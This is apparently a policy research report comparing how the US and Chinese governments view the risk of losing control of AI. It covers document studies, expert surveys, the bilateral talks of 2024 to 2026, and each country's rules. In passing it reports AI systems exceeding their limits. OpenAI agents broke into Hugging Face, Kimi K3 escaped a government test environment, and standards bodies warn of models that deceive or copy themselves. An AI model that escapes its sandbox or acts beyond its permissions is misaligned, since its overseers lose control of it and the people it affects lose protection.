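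This is the only finding from a coded comparison that bears directly on the concern gap, and it suggests greater concern in Washington. It does so even though the sample might have been biased towards showing Chinese concern, since one of the two sources for government documents was a Concordia AI report on AI safety in China. But the American side of the comparison depends heavily on Biden's executive order, which Trump revoked before the study appeared. The coders discussed doubtful cases and an editor checked samples, but they did not measure how often two people working separately would label a passage the same way.

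Labelling the texts required judgment. A state-linked Chinese institute tested whether models would help with hazardous chemicals, as American laboratories do, but classed the subject under "content security", alongside gambling and pornography. A coder has to decide whether the institute and the American laboratories share the same concern. The documents also kept changing. TC260 mentioned AI-made chemical and biological weapons in one 2024 version of its generative AI standard and removed the reference from a later draft.

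Repeating the study today would probably give a different answer. TC260 has since adopted "preventing loss of control" as a principle. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, also point to a national emergency plan of February 2025 that lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. The US federal government has dropped the order that supplied much of the American material, while California and New York have passed laws that cover models evading their developers' control. Siddiqui and colleagues excluded state and provincial rules, so a repeat that used their criteria would reflect the loss of the federal order but leave out the new state laws.

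### Collections that argue a case

MIRI wrote its memos on Chinese statements as advocacy and had no duty to present the other side. But neither edition explains how MIRI searched or what it left out, so readers can't treat the memos as a measurement of Chinese views.

The two editions of MIRI's memo show how much the choice of entries affects the impression it gives. The April 2026 edition has eleven entries, and the three that feature Xi Jinping, Ding Xuexiang and Li Qiang concern nuclear weapons, reckless competition and global governance. None mentions loss of control of AI in general. As evidence of Xi's view on that subject, MIRI quoted *The Economist*'s 2024 judgment that he took the "doomers" seriously. By July Xi had spoken in Shanghai, and MIRI dropped the magazine's opinion and put his speech first among twelve entries, under the statement that he had warned AI could escape human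 control. The quotation has an ellipsis where Xi apparently spoke about AI's direction and regulation, so his brief closing reference to loss of control looks like the main point of the sentence.

MIRI quotes Zeng Yi in three of its twelve entries. Wasil and Durgin quote him too, and both collections include his comparison of people with ants. He also co-wrote the best-known Chinese survey on the subject. Much of the evidence in these three sources comes from one scientist, so a reader who goes through them all may think there is more independent evidence than there is.

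The same kind of material can support the opposite policy. CSET's *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* also draws on public statements by China's top scientists, along with their research and government announcements. It examines how China might reach general AI by other routes, and recommends closer scrutiny of Chinese research and American funding for alternative programmes. Both MIRI and CSET can quote the scientists accurately, although MIRI sees them as potential partners and CSET sees them as competitors.

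### How the method of counting changes the result

Researchers who agree on the material can still disagree about the total, as the figures that Siddiqui and colleagues published for their own sample show. These figures cover all passages about AI risk or governance, not only those about loss of control.

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | 30 | 14 |
| Relevant passages | 241 | 189 |
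| Passages per document | 8 | 14 |
| Passages from party and executive documents only | 82 | 161 |
| Passages per party or executive document | 6 | 18 |

China has more passages in total, but America leads once we adjust for the number of documents, and by about two to one if we count only what the party and the executive wrote. The lead reverses because companies wrote almost half of the Chinese passages, while federal agencies and the White House wrote 85 per cent of the American ones. Document length also affects the comparison, since Biden's order was very long.

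An invented example shows how the comparison can depend on the method of counting. Suppose that in one year prominent Americans make 1,000 public statements about AI, 60 of which mention loss of control, while their Chinese counterparts make 200, 20 of which mention it. America leads by number of mentions, but China leads by mentions as a share of all statements about AI, 10 per cent to 6. If heads of state and ministers made only three of the mentions on each side, an analyst who counted only theirs would report a tie.

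Each of these methods has a bias. Counting mentions favours the country with more free speech and more conferences. Counting shares favours a country where the few people who speak publicly about AI are specialists in its dangers. Counting by rank leaves so few statements that one speech can change the result. None of the three entries on top leaders in MIRI's April memo mentioned loss of control, while one of the four in its July memo did. About half of the July entries describe AI that escapes control or destroys humanity, so China looks much more worried if Zeng's remarks count as much as Xi's. Readers cannot calculate a share from the memos, because MIRI does not say how many Chinese statements about AI it left out.

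### The story of a race

American texts raise a separate problem because many of the people who talk about China want something from the government. *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu and two co-authors, traces how technology companies and investors have used the idea of an AI race with China in testimony, advertisements, essays and submissions to officials. Lu described the research in *Transformer*.

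The examples go back to 2017. According to a *New Yorker* report that Lu cites, Sam Altman told intelligence officials that year that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money. One official later decided that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American work on technology such as facial recognition would leave the country behind its Chinese competitors. In 2024 opponents of a California bill on safety testing warned that it would let China take the lead. When the Trump administration asked for comments on its AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its reply and brought it into every proposal, including one on copyright.

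The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* similarly argues that the supposed arms race is a critical asset for American AI firms because it wins them government patronage. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the study by Ó hÉigeartaigh and his co-authors as evidence that the story has taken hold in America, and adds that China does not yet appear set on racing to superintelligence.

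This research shows why American texts are a poor guide to fear of losing control, though it doesn't measure that fear in either country. An official who repeats a company's warning about China may have no settled view on runaway AI, and a company that wants a contract may stress the race with China while its own scientists worry about safety. Amodei has argued both that AI could be catastrophic and that America must deny China advanced chips, so a researcher classifying his statements could put him on either side. Talk of a race may also affect what people say in China. Samm Sacks told Lu that at a meeting in Shanghai in July 2025, a Chinese participant complained that the first line of the American Action Plan, about a race for global dominance, had made it harder for people in China to argue for safeguards.

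Lu's history relies on telling examples and does not count the occasions when companies asked for something without mentioning China. It also does not cover Chinese companies that use the American threat to win support in Beijing. Lu discloses that *Transformer*'s main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which the article names among the groups that appear to have shaped Biden's policy towards China.

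### Surveys of experts

A survey avoids some of these problems because everyone answers the same question. The best-known Chinese one is *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (2023), by Zeng and Sun, who work at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and a related research centre. They asked about "strong AI", which they defined as AI that matches or surpasses people in every respect. Of their 1,032 respondents, 68 per cent thought it would pose an existential risk to humanity, but 77 per cent thought it should be developed. When respondents described the risks in their own words, they most often said that such AI would be uncontrollable.

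These figures are weaker evidence about Chinese AI experts than they first appear. Zeng and Sun posted the questionnaire online and shared it through the messaging service WeChat, so people chose whether to take part. Fewer than 30 per cent of respondents worked in AI, and those who did were less likely than the rest to see an existential risk. The 63 respondents with academic honours were slightly more worried than the sample as a whole, at 72 per cent, and slightly keener to go ahead, at 79 per cent. The questionnaire ran from May to July 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. Zeng and Sun didn't ask how likely or how near the danger was, and respondents most often chose 2050 as the date when strong AI would arrive.

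In his Jamestown Foundation article on Chinese AI sceptics, Fu cites this survey as showing that most experts view the development of large language models negatively, though he acknowledges that the data predates China's first AI chatbot. But Zeng and Sun asked about strong AI, not language models, and most of their respondents favoured developing it. The survey does show that people can believe a technology might destroy humanity and still want it, which is a reason not to infer policies on AI from concern about its risks.

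Larger international surveys have better samples. AI Impacts, a research group, regularly surveys people who have published in leading AI conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, reports the answers of 2,778 researchers in October 2023. The team compared response rates across groups and found that most were similar. Together, the respondents gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* covers a further round in 2024.

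A smaller survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), asked 111 AI experts about their reasoning. Although 78 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21 per cent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the theory that advanced systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same things, such as self-preservation. The experts fell into two groups, those who saw AI as a controllable tool and those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent. This distinction would help in a comparison with China, where some officials are reportedly confident that they could switch off a dangerous system.

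None of the three international surveys separates Chinese from American respondents in its headline results, so they don't show which country's researchers are more worried. No survey described here samples government officials in either country, so the only evidence in which everyone answers the same questions leaves out the people whose concern matters most for policy.

### What a sound comparison would need

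A better study would use a fixed list of speakers, chosen by office before researchers read what they had said. For each country, it might include the top leader, the ministers for science, commerce and security, the heads of the largest AI companies, and the same number of leading scientists. Researchers would record everything these people said about AI over a set period, including speeches that never mention loss of control. Zeng would count as one scientist, however often he spoke.

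Researchers would also have to compare statements made on similar occasions. Both governments speak at the United Nations and at international AI summits, so those speeches are easy to pair. Domestic statements are harder to pair because Politburo study sessions and adversarial congressional hearings have no counterpart in the other country. Researchers could instead group statements by audience, such as foreigners, the speaker's own officials, or scientists. They would also need to wait, since the Chinese Communist Party sometimes publishes a fuller text of a speech months later.

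Coders should work in both languages without knowing which country a passage comes from, but the language can reveal this. One solution is to translate every text into the other language, remove names and places, and have one team code the whole set in Chinese while another codes it in English. If the teams disagreed about a passage, the translation might have introduced or obscured the concern. Both teams would need to label loss of control, misuse and censorship separately and publish how often their members agreed.

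A survey could use the same questions in both countries and draw its sample from lists of published researchers. The questions should cover how likely loss of control is, how soon it might happen and what respondents would give up to prevent it. Serving officials would be the hardest to include, because Chinese officials are unlikely to answer a foreign questionnaire frankly and American officials may need permission. Retired officials and current advisers are probably the closest substitutes.

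## What officials said to each other in closed talks

What the two governments tell each other in private is a useful check on public statements and surveys, because politicians choose their public words for an audience and serving officials seldom answer surveys frankly. The check is imperfect, since the people who describe a closed meeting decide what to disclose and when. The fullest accounts cover a single day of talks in Geneva in 2024. Much less has come out about the 2026 talks, although more senior people took part.

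### Geneva, May 2024

Biden and Xi approved talks on AI when they met at Woodside, California, in November 2023. The Los Angeles Times reported in May 2026 that Xi and his foreign minister had seemed serious at the time about setting up an emergency line for AI between the two capitals. The talks took place in a Geneva hotel on 14 May 2024 and lasted seven hours, with about nine officials on each side.

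Bloomberg's *Seven Hours in Geneva Hotel Highlight US-China Struggle on AI* (2024) gives the account of two anonymous Biden administration officials, who called the talks cordial. Elizabeth Kelly, the director of the US AI Safety Institute, led a long presentation on testing and monitoring AI systems. The Americans hoped to learn how China assessed high-impact risks and planned to regulate them. They also complained that China was misusing AI, in some cases at the expense of human rights. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, and his delegation complained about American export controls and limits on investment. Both sides stressed that they wanted to prevent disasters such as a nuclear war started by a computer. They reached no concrete agreement and set no date for another meeting.

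Two years later, four people who attended gave the Los Angeles Times a gloomier account. They said the Americans arrived with high hopes but were quickly disappointed when the Chinese side treated runaway AI as an academic worry and turned the discussion to export controls.

Both governments had also made brief public statements after the talks, some of which appear in Keaten and Chan's *In first AI dialogue, US cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China*, an Associated Press report. The four accounts cover different parts of the conversation:

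| Who gave the account | When | What the Americans raised | What the Chinese raised | Runaway AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US National Security Council | The next day | Misuse of AI by China and others | Nothing reported | Nothing reported |
| Chinese government | Soon after | Nothing reported | American "restrictions and pressure" | Nothing reported |
| Two Biden officials | About a week later | Misuse, human rights, testing and monitoring | Export controls, investment limits | Nothing reported |
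| Four people who attended | Two years later | Runaway AI | Export controls | Chinese side thought it almost theoretical |

These accounts can all be true, since diplomats can dismiss an argument cordially. The evidence is strongest for the Chinese complaint about American restrictions, because Beijing announced it and American officials confirmed it. The dismissal of runaway AI is less certain, because the account comes from one newspaper, the *Los Angeles Times*, long after the talks. The newspaper doesn't give the nationality of its four sources, but it tells the story from the American side and names only one participant, an American. No Chinese participant seems to have given a comparable account.

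If the four are right, Chinese diplomats dismissed a danger that other parts of the Chinese state were writing about. Seven months before the Geneva talks, Xi had called for AI to remain under human control. The standards committee TC260 had already warned companies about models that deceive people or copy themselves, and four months after the talks it described a future AI that might seize control from humans.

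One explanation is that the people who wrote those texts did not lead the talks. A contributor to ChinaFile's forum *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*, published in June 2026, noted that foreign ministry officials, not technical experts, had headed the Chinese delegation. At the time, Sheehan drew a similar conclusion from Yang's presence, telling Bloomberg that China appeared to treat the dialogue as part of managing its relations with America, while the Americans treated it as part of managing AI risk.

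Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, offered two more explanations in an interview with the Los Angeles Times. He said Chinese officials suspect a trap whenever Americans propose limits on a technology. A Chinese diplomat who agreed that advanced AI might escape control would also have strengthened the American case for keeping advanced chips out of China. But Sullivan thought the doubt was also sincere. He considered Beijing less "AGI-pilled" than Washington, meaning less convinced that human-level AI was coming soon and would change everything. He thought talk of misalignment and loss of control therefore seemed "a bit abstract" to people who were busy putting AI into factories and services.

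Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at Biden's State Department and took part in the Geneva talks, doubted Chinese claims to have no interest in AGI and to know little about its risks. Chinese technologists follow American AI closely, he said, and their companies trail at the frontier because they lack computing power, not by choice.

Sullivan's reading fits the Chinese documents of 2024. That September, TC260 listed loss of control last among the risks, while saying that it could not be ruled out. An official who agreed with the committee could honestly have told the Americans that the problem was still mostly theoretical. The Geneva accounts therefore suggest that some Chinese officials knew about the risk but gave it low priority.

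The accounts of the Geneva talks also count against the suspicion that Beijing talks about AI safety only to please foreigners. The Americans wanted to hear such talk in Geneva, but by these accounts the Chinese delegation did not offer it. Beijing was more interested that spring in appealing to developing countries. Bloomberg reported that it was drafting a United Nations resolution on closing the AI gap between rich and developing countries.

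The Americans also had mixed aims. The National Security Council chose to tell the public about Chinese misuse of AI, and officials ruled out sharing research with China, which they regarded as an adversary. The United States also announced steep new tariffs on Chinese goods on the day of the talks. Jennifer Welch of Bloomberg Economics, a former China director at the council, noted that the Chinese came even though the Americans had made no secret of the tariffs beforehand. She took this as a sign that the Chinese government had its own worries about how people might use AI.

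### Lima and the change of president

Biden and Xi's only agreement on AI, reached in Lima, Peru, in November 2024, was that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement arose from the one fear that both delegations had stressed in Geneva. Sullivan called it "a breaking of the seal" because it showed that the two governments could agree on something about AI.

The agreement is weak evidence of how either government viewed loss of control in general. It concerns the decision to use nuclear weapons, which leaders can keep by not delegating it to a machine. A system that escaped control would leave them no such choice. A president who thought loss of control was science fiction would still have good reasons to keep AI out of nuclear decisions, such as false alarms, software faults and the wish to make them himself. The promise also required little of either leader,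 since neither is known to have wanted to delegate the decision. Promising to limit how capable AI systems become would have meant giving up much more.

Sullivan says he told the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue, but that they took a "far more laissez-faire" view and did not seem very interested. He served the other party, so he has a motive to contrast his successors' record with his own, but Vance's speech in Paris a few weeks after the inauguration makes Sullivan's account believable. The dialogue had already slowed under Biden. Officials left the Geneva session with no follow-up meeting planned, and in June 2026 the ChinaFile contributor still described it as the only round of AI talks between the governments.

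### Mythos and the Beijing summit

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software that the company would not release it to the public. In May, officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm in both capitals about the model had prompted quiet discussions of an emergency channel before Trump's visit to Beijing. A senior administration official said the White House wanted to use the leaders' meeting to open a conversation but hadn't decided how formal the channel would be.

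The interest seems to have come from a small group near the top. Aalok Mehta of CSIS told the newspaper that American policymakers gave almost no support to formal talks with China on governing AI because they saw a winner-take-all race. In April, the White House science office had also accused Chinese actors of copying American models on an industrial scale, though it did not say that Beijing approved.

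In an interview during the summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the "two AI superpowers are going to start talking". He said they would agree on good practices to keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors", which is a concern about misuse. Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, confirmed that the two countries would set up a dialogue between their governments. Neither side disclosed much more.

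Chinese interest in Mythos also had a lot to do with cybersecurity. Another ChinaFile contributor wrote that Chinese officials had sought access to the model without success, and that the prospect of someone using it against China probably worried the leadership greatly. Chinese security companies said openly that they had nothing comparable, and some wanted to build it. In Geneva the Americans had raised a concern that the Chinese did not share, but two years later both governments were worried about hackers. Mythos thus gave them a reason to talk even if they did not believe AI might escape its makers' control.

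### The September agreement

Officials next discussed AI at trade talks in New York on 20 September 2026. Vice Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side, and Bessent led the American side with Jamieson Greer, the trade representative. Xinhua's *China, U.S. have candid, in-depth, constructive exchanges during consultations* (2026) mentions AI only in its closing sentence, which refers to "dialogues on AI-related issues". Four days later a Chinese commerce ministry spokesman called this the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Neither report names a technical specialist or describes what the officials discussed.

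Trump and Xi then met in Washington. The White House said they had agreed on a Super Intelligence Dialogue and a channel for the two governments to tell each other about AI incidents, according to *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026). The White House also said both leaders had accepted Trump's term "super intelligence". The dialogue was to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

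Guo used the ordinary term, AI, when he spoke about the dialogue on 28 September. He said China was willing to keep talking, and presented the talks as a way to spread AI's benefits and as part of the stable relationship Beijing wanted with Washington after the summit with Xi. He repeated that the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI. His reported remarks did not mention loss of control.

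Sheehan's description of the Chinese approach in 2024 therefore still fits, but the American approach has moved closer to it. The director of a safety institute made the main American presentation in Geneva, whereas in 2026 the treasury secretary and the trade representative ran the talks, which also covered tariffs and farm purchases. Bessent and He have direct access to their leaders, so they can settle matters that Kelly and Yang could not. AI safety is also now in the same negotiation as chip controls, which took over the Geneva meeting.

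### Shenzhen, November 2026

On 6 November He, Bessent and Greer held a video call. According to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2026), they discussed how to carry out what the two leaders had agreed, and the Chinese side protested against new American restrictions. Xinhua's article does not mention the AI dialogue.

Bessent gave the fullest account of the dialogue's purpose four days later, in a speech in New York. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he wanted it to guard against shared risks and prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". He also expected them to warn each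 other directly of serious incidents. He said nobody should have illusions about the differences between the two countries.

In May, Bessent had spoken of keeping models away from dangerous people. His aims now included testing models and keeping humans in command, which are also ways to prevent loss of control, though he did not describe a system that might resist its operators. He was speaking in public about talks that had barely begun, so the speech is evidence of what the US government was ready to say it wanted, but it cannot show what American officials said to He Lifeng.

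It is unclear whether the promised November round took place. VOA had reported that officials were expected to hold it during or around the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, and Bessent said Trump's meeting with Xi there would "advance" the dialogue. The Chinese commerce ministry announced that another new body, the Board of Trade, had held its first meeting by video on 13 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Neither government seems to have announced a separate AI session. Officials may have met quietly, or the governments may have counted the leaders' meeting as the next exchange.

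That meeting, on 19 November, lasted about an hour. Television pictures showed Trump with Bessent, Greer, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, among others. Xi brought He Lifeng, Foreign Minister Wang Yi and Cai Qi, a senior party official. None of them works mainly on AI, so if this was the November round, the talks were among politicians and trade negotiators.

Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which relied on Xinhua. He uses almost the same wording in public. The summary doesn't prove that he says the same thing in private, because the Chinese government wrote it for publication and may have put the familiar phrase in place of whatever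 he actually said.

The next day, Bessent described a more specific understanding, telling CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him describing the agreement in two ways. In one, humans would take part in "any military decisions" of this kind. In the other, they would have to be involved before either country launched a "major military operation", which would leave smaller actions to machines.

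VOA reported that the understanding did not appear in any written statement after the talks. The leaders did publish a joint declaration with Vladimir Putin on reducing nuclear risks that day, so they could have put an AI commitment in writing if both had wanted one. *Global Times* reported Xi's general remark about human control but no military pledge. Bessent may have been describing a separate exchange or giving a military meaning to the general remark.

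Even if Xi agreed to everything Bessent described, the understanding, like the Lima agreement, covers only what commanders choose to delegate to AI and would not stop a company from losing control of a civilian system. But it covers much more than nuclear weapons, and it could slow both armed forces somewhat. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's army wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its enemies. He thought that without clear limits, commanders under pressure would come to rely on whatever the AI recommended.

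Trump also said at the White House the same day that he and Xi were going to do "some joint guardrails", because super intelligence "may be too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), a report by National Public Radio, noted that nobody had explained what the guardrails would be, when the two countries would negotiate them or how they would apply. His remark is the closest Trump has come to saying that AI might become too powerful, but he has not explained what he fears it would do.

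No participant has yet described the 2026 talks as frankly as the four people described Geneva. We know what officials said they had discussed or hoped to discuss, but almost nothing about how either side reacted when the other raised a risk. The dismissal in Geneva took two years to become public, so later accounts may also change our understanding of the 2026 talks.

### What sceptics and supporters expect

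Remler's doubts come from earlier negotiations. In talks about China's entry into the World Trade Organization and about hacking under President Obama, Beijing presented itself as the weaker party and won terms that many in Washington later regretted, according to the Los Angeles Times. Chinese negotiators could do the same with AI, since their companies are behind. They could argue that the Americans should stop because only they are racing towards AGI. A ChinaFile contributor summarises the case of other critics, who expect Beijing to use any dialogue as a pretext to complain about export controls, as it did in Geneva. These critics also doubt that either side could verify an agreement.

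Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks the talks' modest results in September may be close to the most the relationship allows. America is ahead in AI, but China is near enough to believe it can catch up, so neither wants to accept limits. He still sees some value in the dialogue, VOA reports, because it could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence.

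Cui Fan, a trade scholar in Beijing, thinks Washington wants the two countries to manage AI's risks jointly while America keeps its technological advantage, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). Bessent more or less confirmed this in the CNBC interview in which he announced the military understanding, saying that an American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Three days before the leaders met, the Commerce Department had tightened the rules on China's access to advanced chips. The two aims may be compatible, but pursuing both gives Chinese officials reason to suspect a trap of the kind Sullivan described.

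Supporters of the incident channel mostly avoid the question of trust by proposing only limited cooperation. Paul Triolo, now at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that one likely reason to use the channel would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other internet systems in either country. He said it could stay useful even when relations are tense, provided both sides protected sensitive information. But each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, since it can only pass on warnings it has received. Kyle Chan expects the two sides to focus on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

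The choice between Triolo's trigger and Chan's affects which loss-of-control incidents the two governments would report to each other. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they did what Triolo describes, but they probably did not cause enough harm to meet Chan's standard. A high threshold would therefore have excluded one of the clearest known cases of AI agents acting outside their operators' control. A lower one would cover such cases, but American officials would then have to tell Beijing about embarrassing failures at their leading companies, and Chinese officials would have to tell Washington about failures at theirs.

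## What each government has required, funded and enforced

Rules and testing are better evidence than speeches and closed talks of what a government will give up to reduce a risk, because rules can delay products and testing takes money and skilled staff. But most AI rules in both countries exist for reasons other than loss of control, so each rule's purpose matters.

| Measure | Main target | Binding? | Bearing on loss of control |
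|---|---|---|---|
| China: registration and testing of generative AI (2023) | Forbidden content | Yes | Little |
| China: AI in the national emergency plan (2025) | "AI security" incidents | Directs officials | Possible, but unspecified |
| China: curbs on the OpenClaw agent (2026) | Data security | Yes, for state bodies | Direct, but mild |
| China: guidelines on agents (May 2026) | Privacy leaks, unauthorised actions, runaway behaviour | Mostly not yet | Direct, but mild |
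| China: draft export controls (October 2026) | Misuse, trade secrets | Only a registration duty so far | Indirect |
| US: federal testing centre (renamed 2025) | Security risks | No | Partial |
| US: order on testing new models (June 2026) | Cyberattacks | No | Indirect |
| California's law (in force 2026) | Catastrophic risks | Yes | Direct |
| New York's law (in force January 2027) | Catastrophic risks | Yes | Direct |

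### Registration and testing in China

China's internet regulators first made rules for recommendation algorithms, in 2021, and then for deepfakes. Their most influential rule, from 2023, covers generative AI. Its main purpose is to stop public chatbots from breaking China's controls on information, according to *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China* (Sheehan, 2026). A company must register its model and test it before release. The model must give acceptable answers to at least 90 per cent of questions on sensitive subjects, which range from subversion to age discrimination.

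Under the rule, some companies waited months for permission to launch, and others gave up on generative AI and turned to industrial uses. Beijing accepted this harm to the industry to protect its control over information. It has not imposed similar delays to test whether a model would deceive its operators or copy itself. Zhang and colleagues, some of whom work at Chinese universities, recommend that regulators start requiring tests for catastrophic risks.

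The rule also applies too late to prevent some accidents. It covers services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people, so a company can experiment with a model in its own laboratory without registering it. A registration rule like China's would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from breaking into Hugging Face in July 2026, because they were still being tested.

Newer measures have not filled the gap. China's October 2025 amendments to its Cybersecurity Law added general language on monitoring and assessing AI risks. In July 2026 the authorities began to build a standard safety test for large models, but *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) lists data leaks and false answers as the problems the test addresses.

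Sheehan thinks the system is useful for more than censorship. In his article on "AI safety in parallel", he writes that regulators have reused their registration and testing tools to label AI-generated content, restrain companion chatbots and, most recently, begin to control agents. Regulators understood the technology only crudely in 2022, but they have learned more through years of meetings with companies. If Beijing decided to test models for self-replication, it could probably add the test to a process that companies already know. This makes it easier for China to act on loss of control, but it doesn't show that officials want to.

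### Agents and emergencies

The May 2026 guidelines on agents are the first Chinese government policy covered here to treat loss of control as a practical problem with products already on sale. In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official listed privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and "behavioral loss-of-control" (行为失控) among the dangers of agents. The official also cited the government's target that more than 70 per cent of users adopt agents and similar products by 2027. The government is therefore trying to restrain agents while promoting their rapid adoption.

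Three Chinese agencies wrote guidelines for AI agents, which are translated in full in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*. The agencies want developers to separate decisions that only the user may make, those that need the user's permission and those that an agent may make alone. In sensitive industries, regulators are to decide where companies may use agents, and can require registration, testing and product recalls. Makers of office and entertainment agents will mostly assess themselves.

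According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, the guidelines require developers to get better at detecting and stopping improper behaviour. In the translation, that passage reads more like a research plan than a requirement, because it appears in a list of technical goals, after better training data and longer memory for agents, and carries no deadline or penalty. Most of the enforceable detail depends on later rules and standards.

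According to Geopolitechs, catastrophic risk is not central to the guidelines. Many Chinese experts think American scenarios wrongly assume that a runaway agent would have unlimited resources and permissions, when people can cap its computing power, spending and access. This may explain why the agencies focus more on what an agent is allowed to do than on what it might try. Such limits are useful only if the agent cannot get round them, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 got out of a British government test environment in August 2026, according to the same Reuters report.

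China's central regulators have already restricted one AI agent, OpenClaw, at government agencies and state-owned companies. The free program, which can operate a user's computer, had spread quickly through Chinese technology companies and local governments in early 2026. China's computer emergency team warned that OpenClaw might misinterpret an instruction and delete emails or essential production data. Zhang and colleagues call this a limited but real case of an AI system departing from its user's intentions. The regulators said their concern was data security, and anyone could still switch the program off. The episode shows that Beijing will act quickly against a mild loss of control when its own data is at risk.

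China's emergency planning covers more serious dangers, though only in general terms. The national plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents with earthquakes and epidemics, and calls for "mass monitoring and prevention" of such hazards. Zhang and colleagues take the list as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic AI risks. But the list also includes network data security, and an official could take "AI security" to mean hacking and leaks.

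TC260, the standards committee, issued a more detailed guide for providers of generative AI in September 2025. It sorts incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and advises companies on how to prepare for, detect, contain and recover from an emergency. Its examples include AI-generated cyberattacks and models that someone has tampered with. Following the guide would make a company better able to stop a runaway system, but it is not binding. Zhang and colleagues think China's preparation is still underdeveloped at the research and development stage, before a dangerous model exists.

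### The China AI Safety and Development Association

In February 2025, on the sidelines of the AI summit in Paris, China launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, a counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and the United States. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) gives the fullest account. The people who built the association include Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, whose warnings about AI are well known, and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister. Several groups in Beijing and Shanghai had competed to become China's official institute. The association took in many of the leading institutions, so the government did not have to pick one group over the others.

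When Singer and colleagues wrote about it in June 2025, they found no separate staff, research teams or budget, and its website was only in English. It also did not appear to be set up to test models, although members such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory already did so. Its name put "safety" before "development" in English but after it in Chinese.

Singer and colleagues conclude that Beijing probably backed the association mainly to gain a place in international discussions of AI. The evidence is circumstantial but consistent with that motive, since a body meant to protect the Chinese public would need laboratories more than an English website. But they think the founders sincerely fear catastrophe.

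The association's choice of subject supports that view of the founders. France and India had announced their own institutes a month earlier without mentioning that advanced AI might be hard to control, so China could have joined the countries with such institutes without mentioning it either. Yet in the document it presented in Paris, the association calls for early warnings about AI systems that may pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans".

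It has since had some domestic role. In July 2025 it convened the session where Chinese companies updated their voluntary safety commitments, and five companies signed for the first time. The new text includes a commitment to assess the risk of people abusing AI in "frontier fields", which is about misuse more than loss of control.

### Limits on sending models abroad

Xi renewed China's commitment to open-source models in July 2026, but in October the country's commerce and science ministries proposed to ban or require licences for exports of 23 AI technologies, including the core technology of the largest models. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, a commerce ministry spokesperson said that one aim was to "ensure that AI remains under human control", but described the danger as hostile groups misusing AI to attack infrastructure,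 defence companies or government systems.

A model would need a licence if it had at least two trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), took at least 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to train, or ranked among the world's top ten on measures such as performance or usage. Biden's 2023 order used the same computing threshold. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that no released Chinese model was thought to have reached that threshold, but that four had at least two trillion parameters. In ChinaTalk's view, the controls on frontier models are mainly meant to protect intellectual property.

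One proposed Chinese export ban seems more relevant to loss of control. Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* lists escaping from test environments and self-replication among the abilities the ban covers. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) describes the same item as technology for producing malicious code and avoiding detection. On that description, the ban targets hacking tools, and self-replication need not mean loss of control of AI, since computer viruses copied themselves long before modern AI. An export ban would also leave Chinese companies free to build and run such systems in China.

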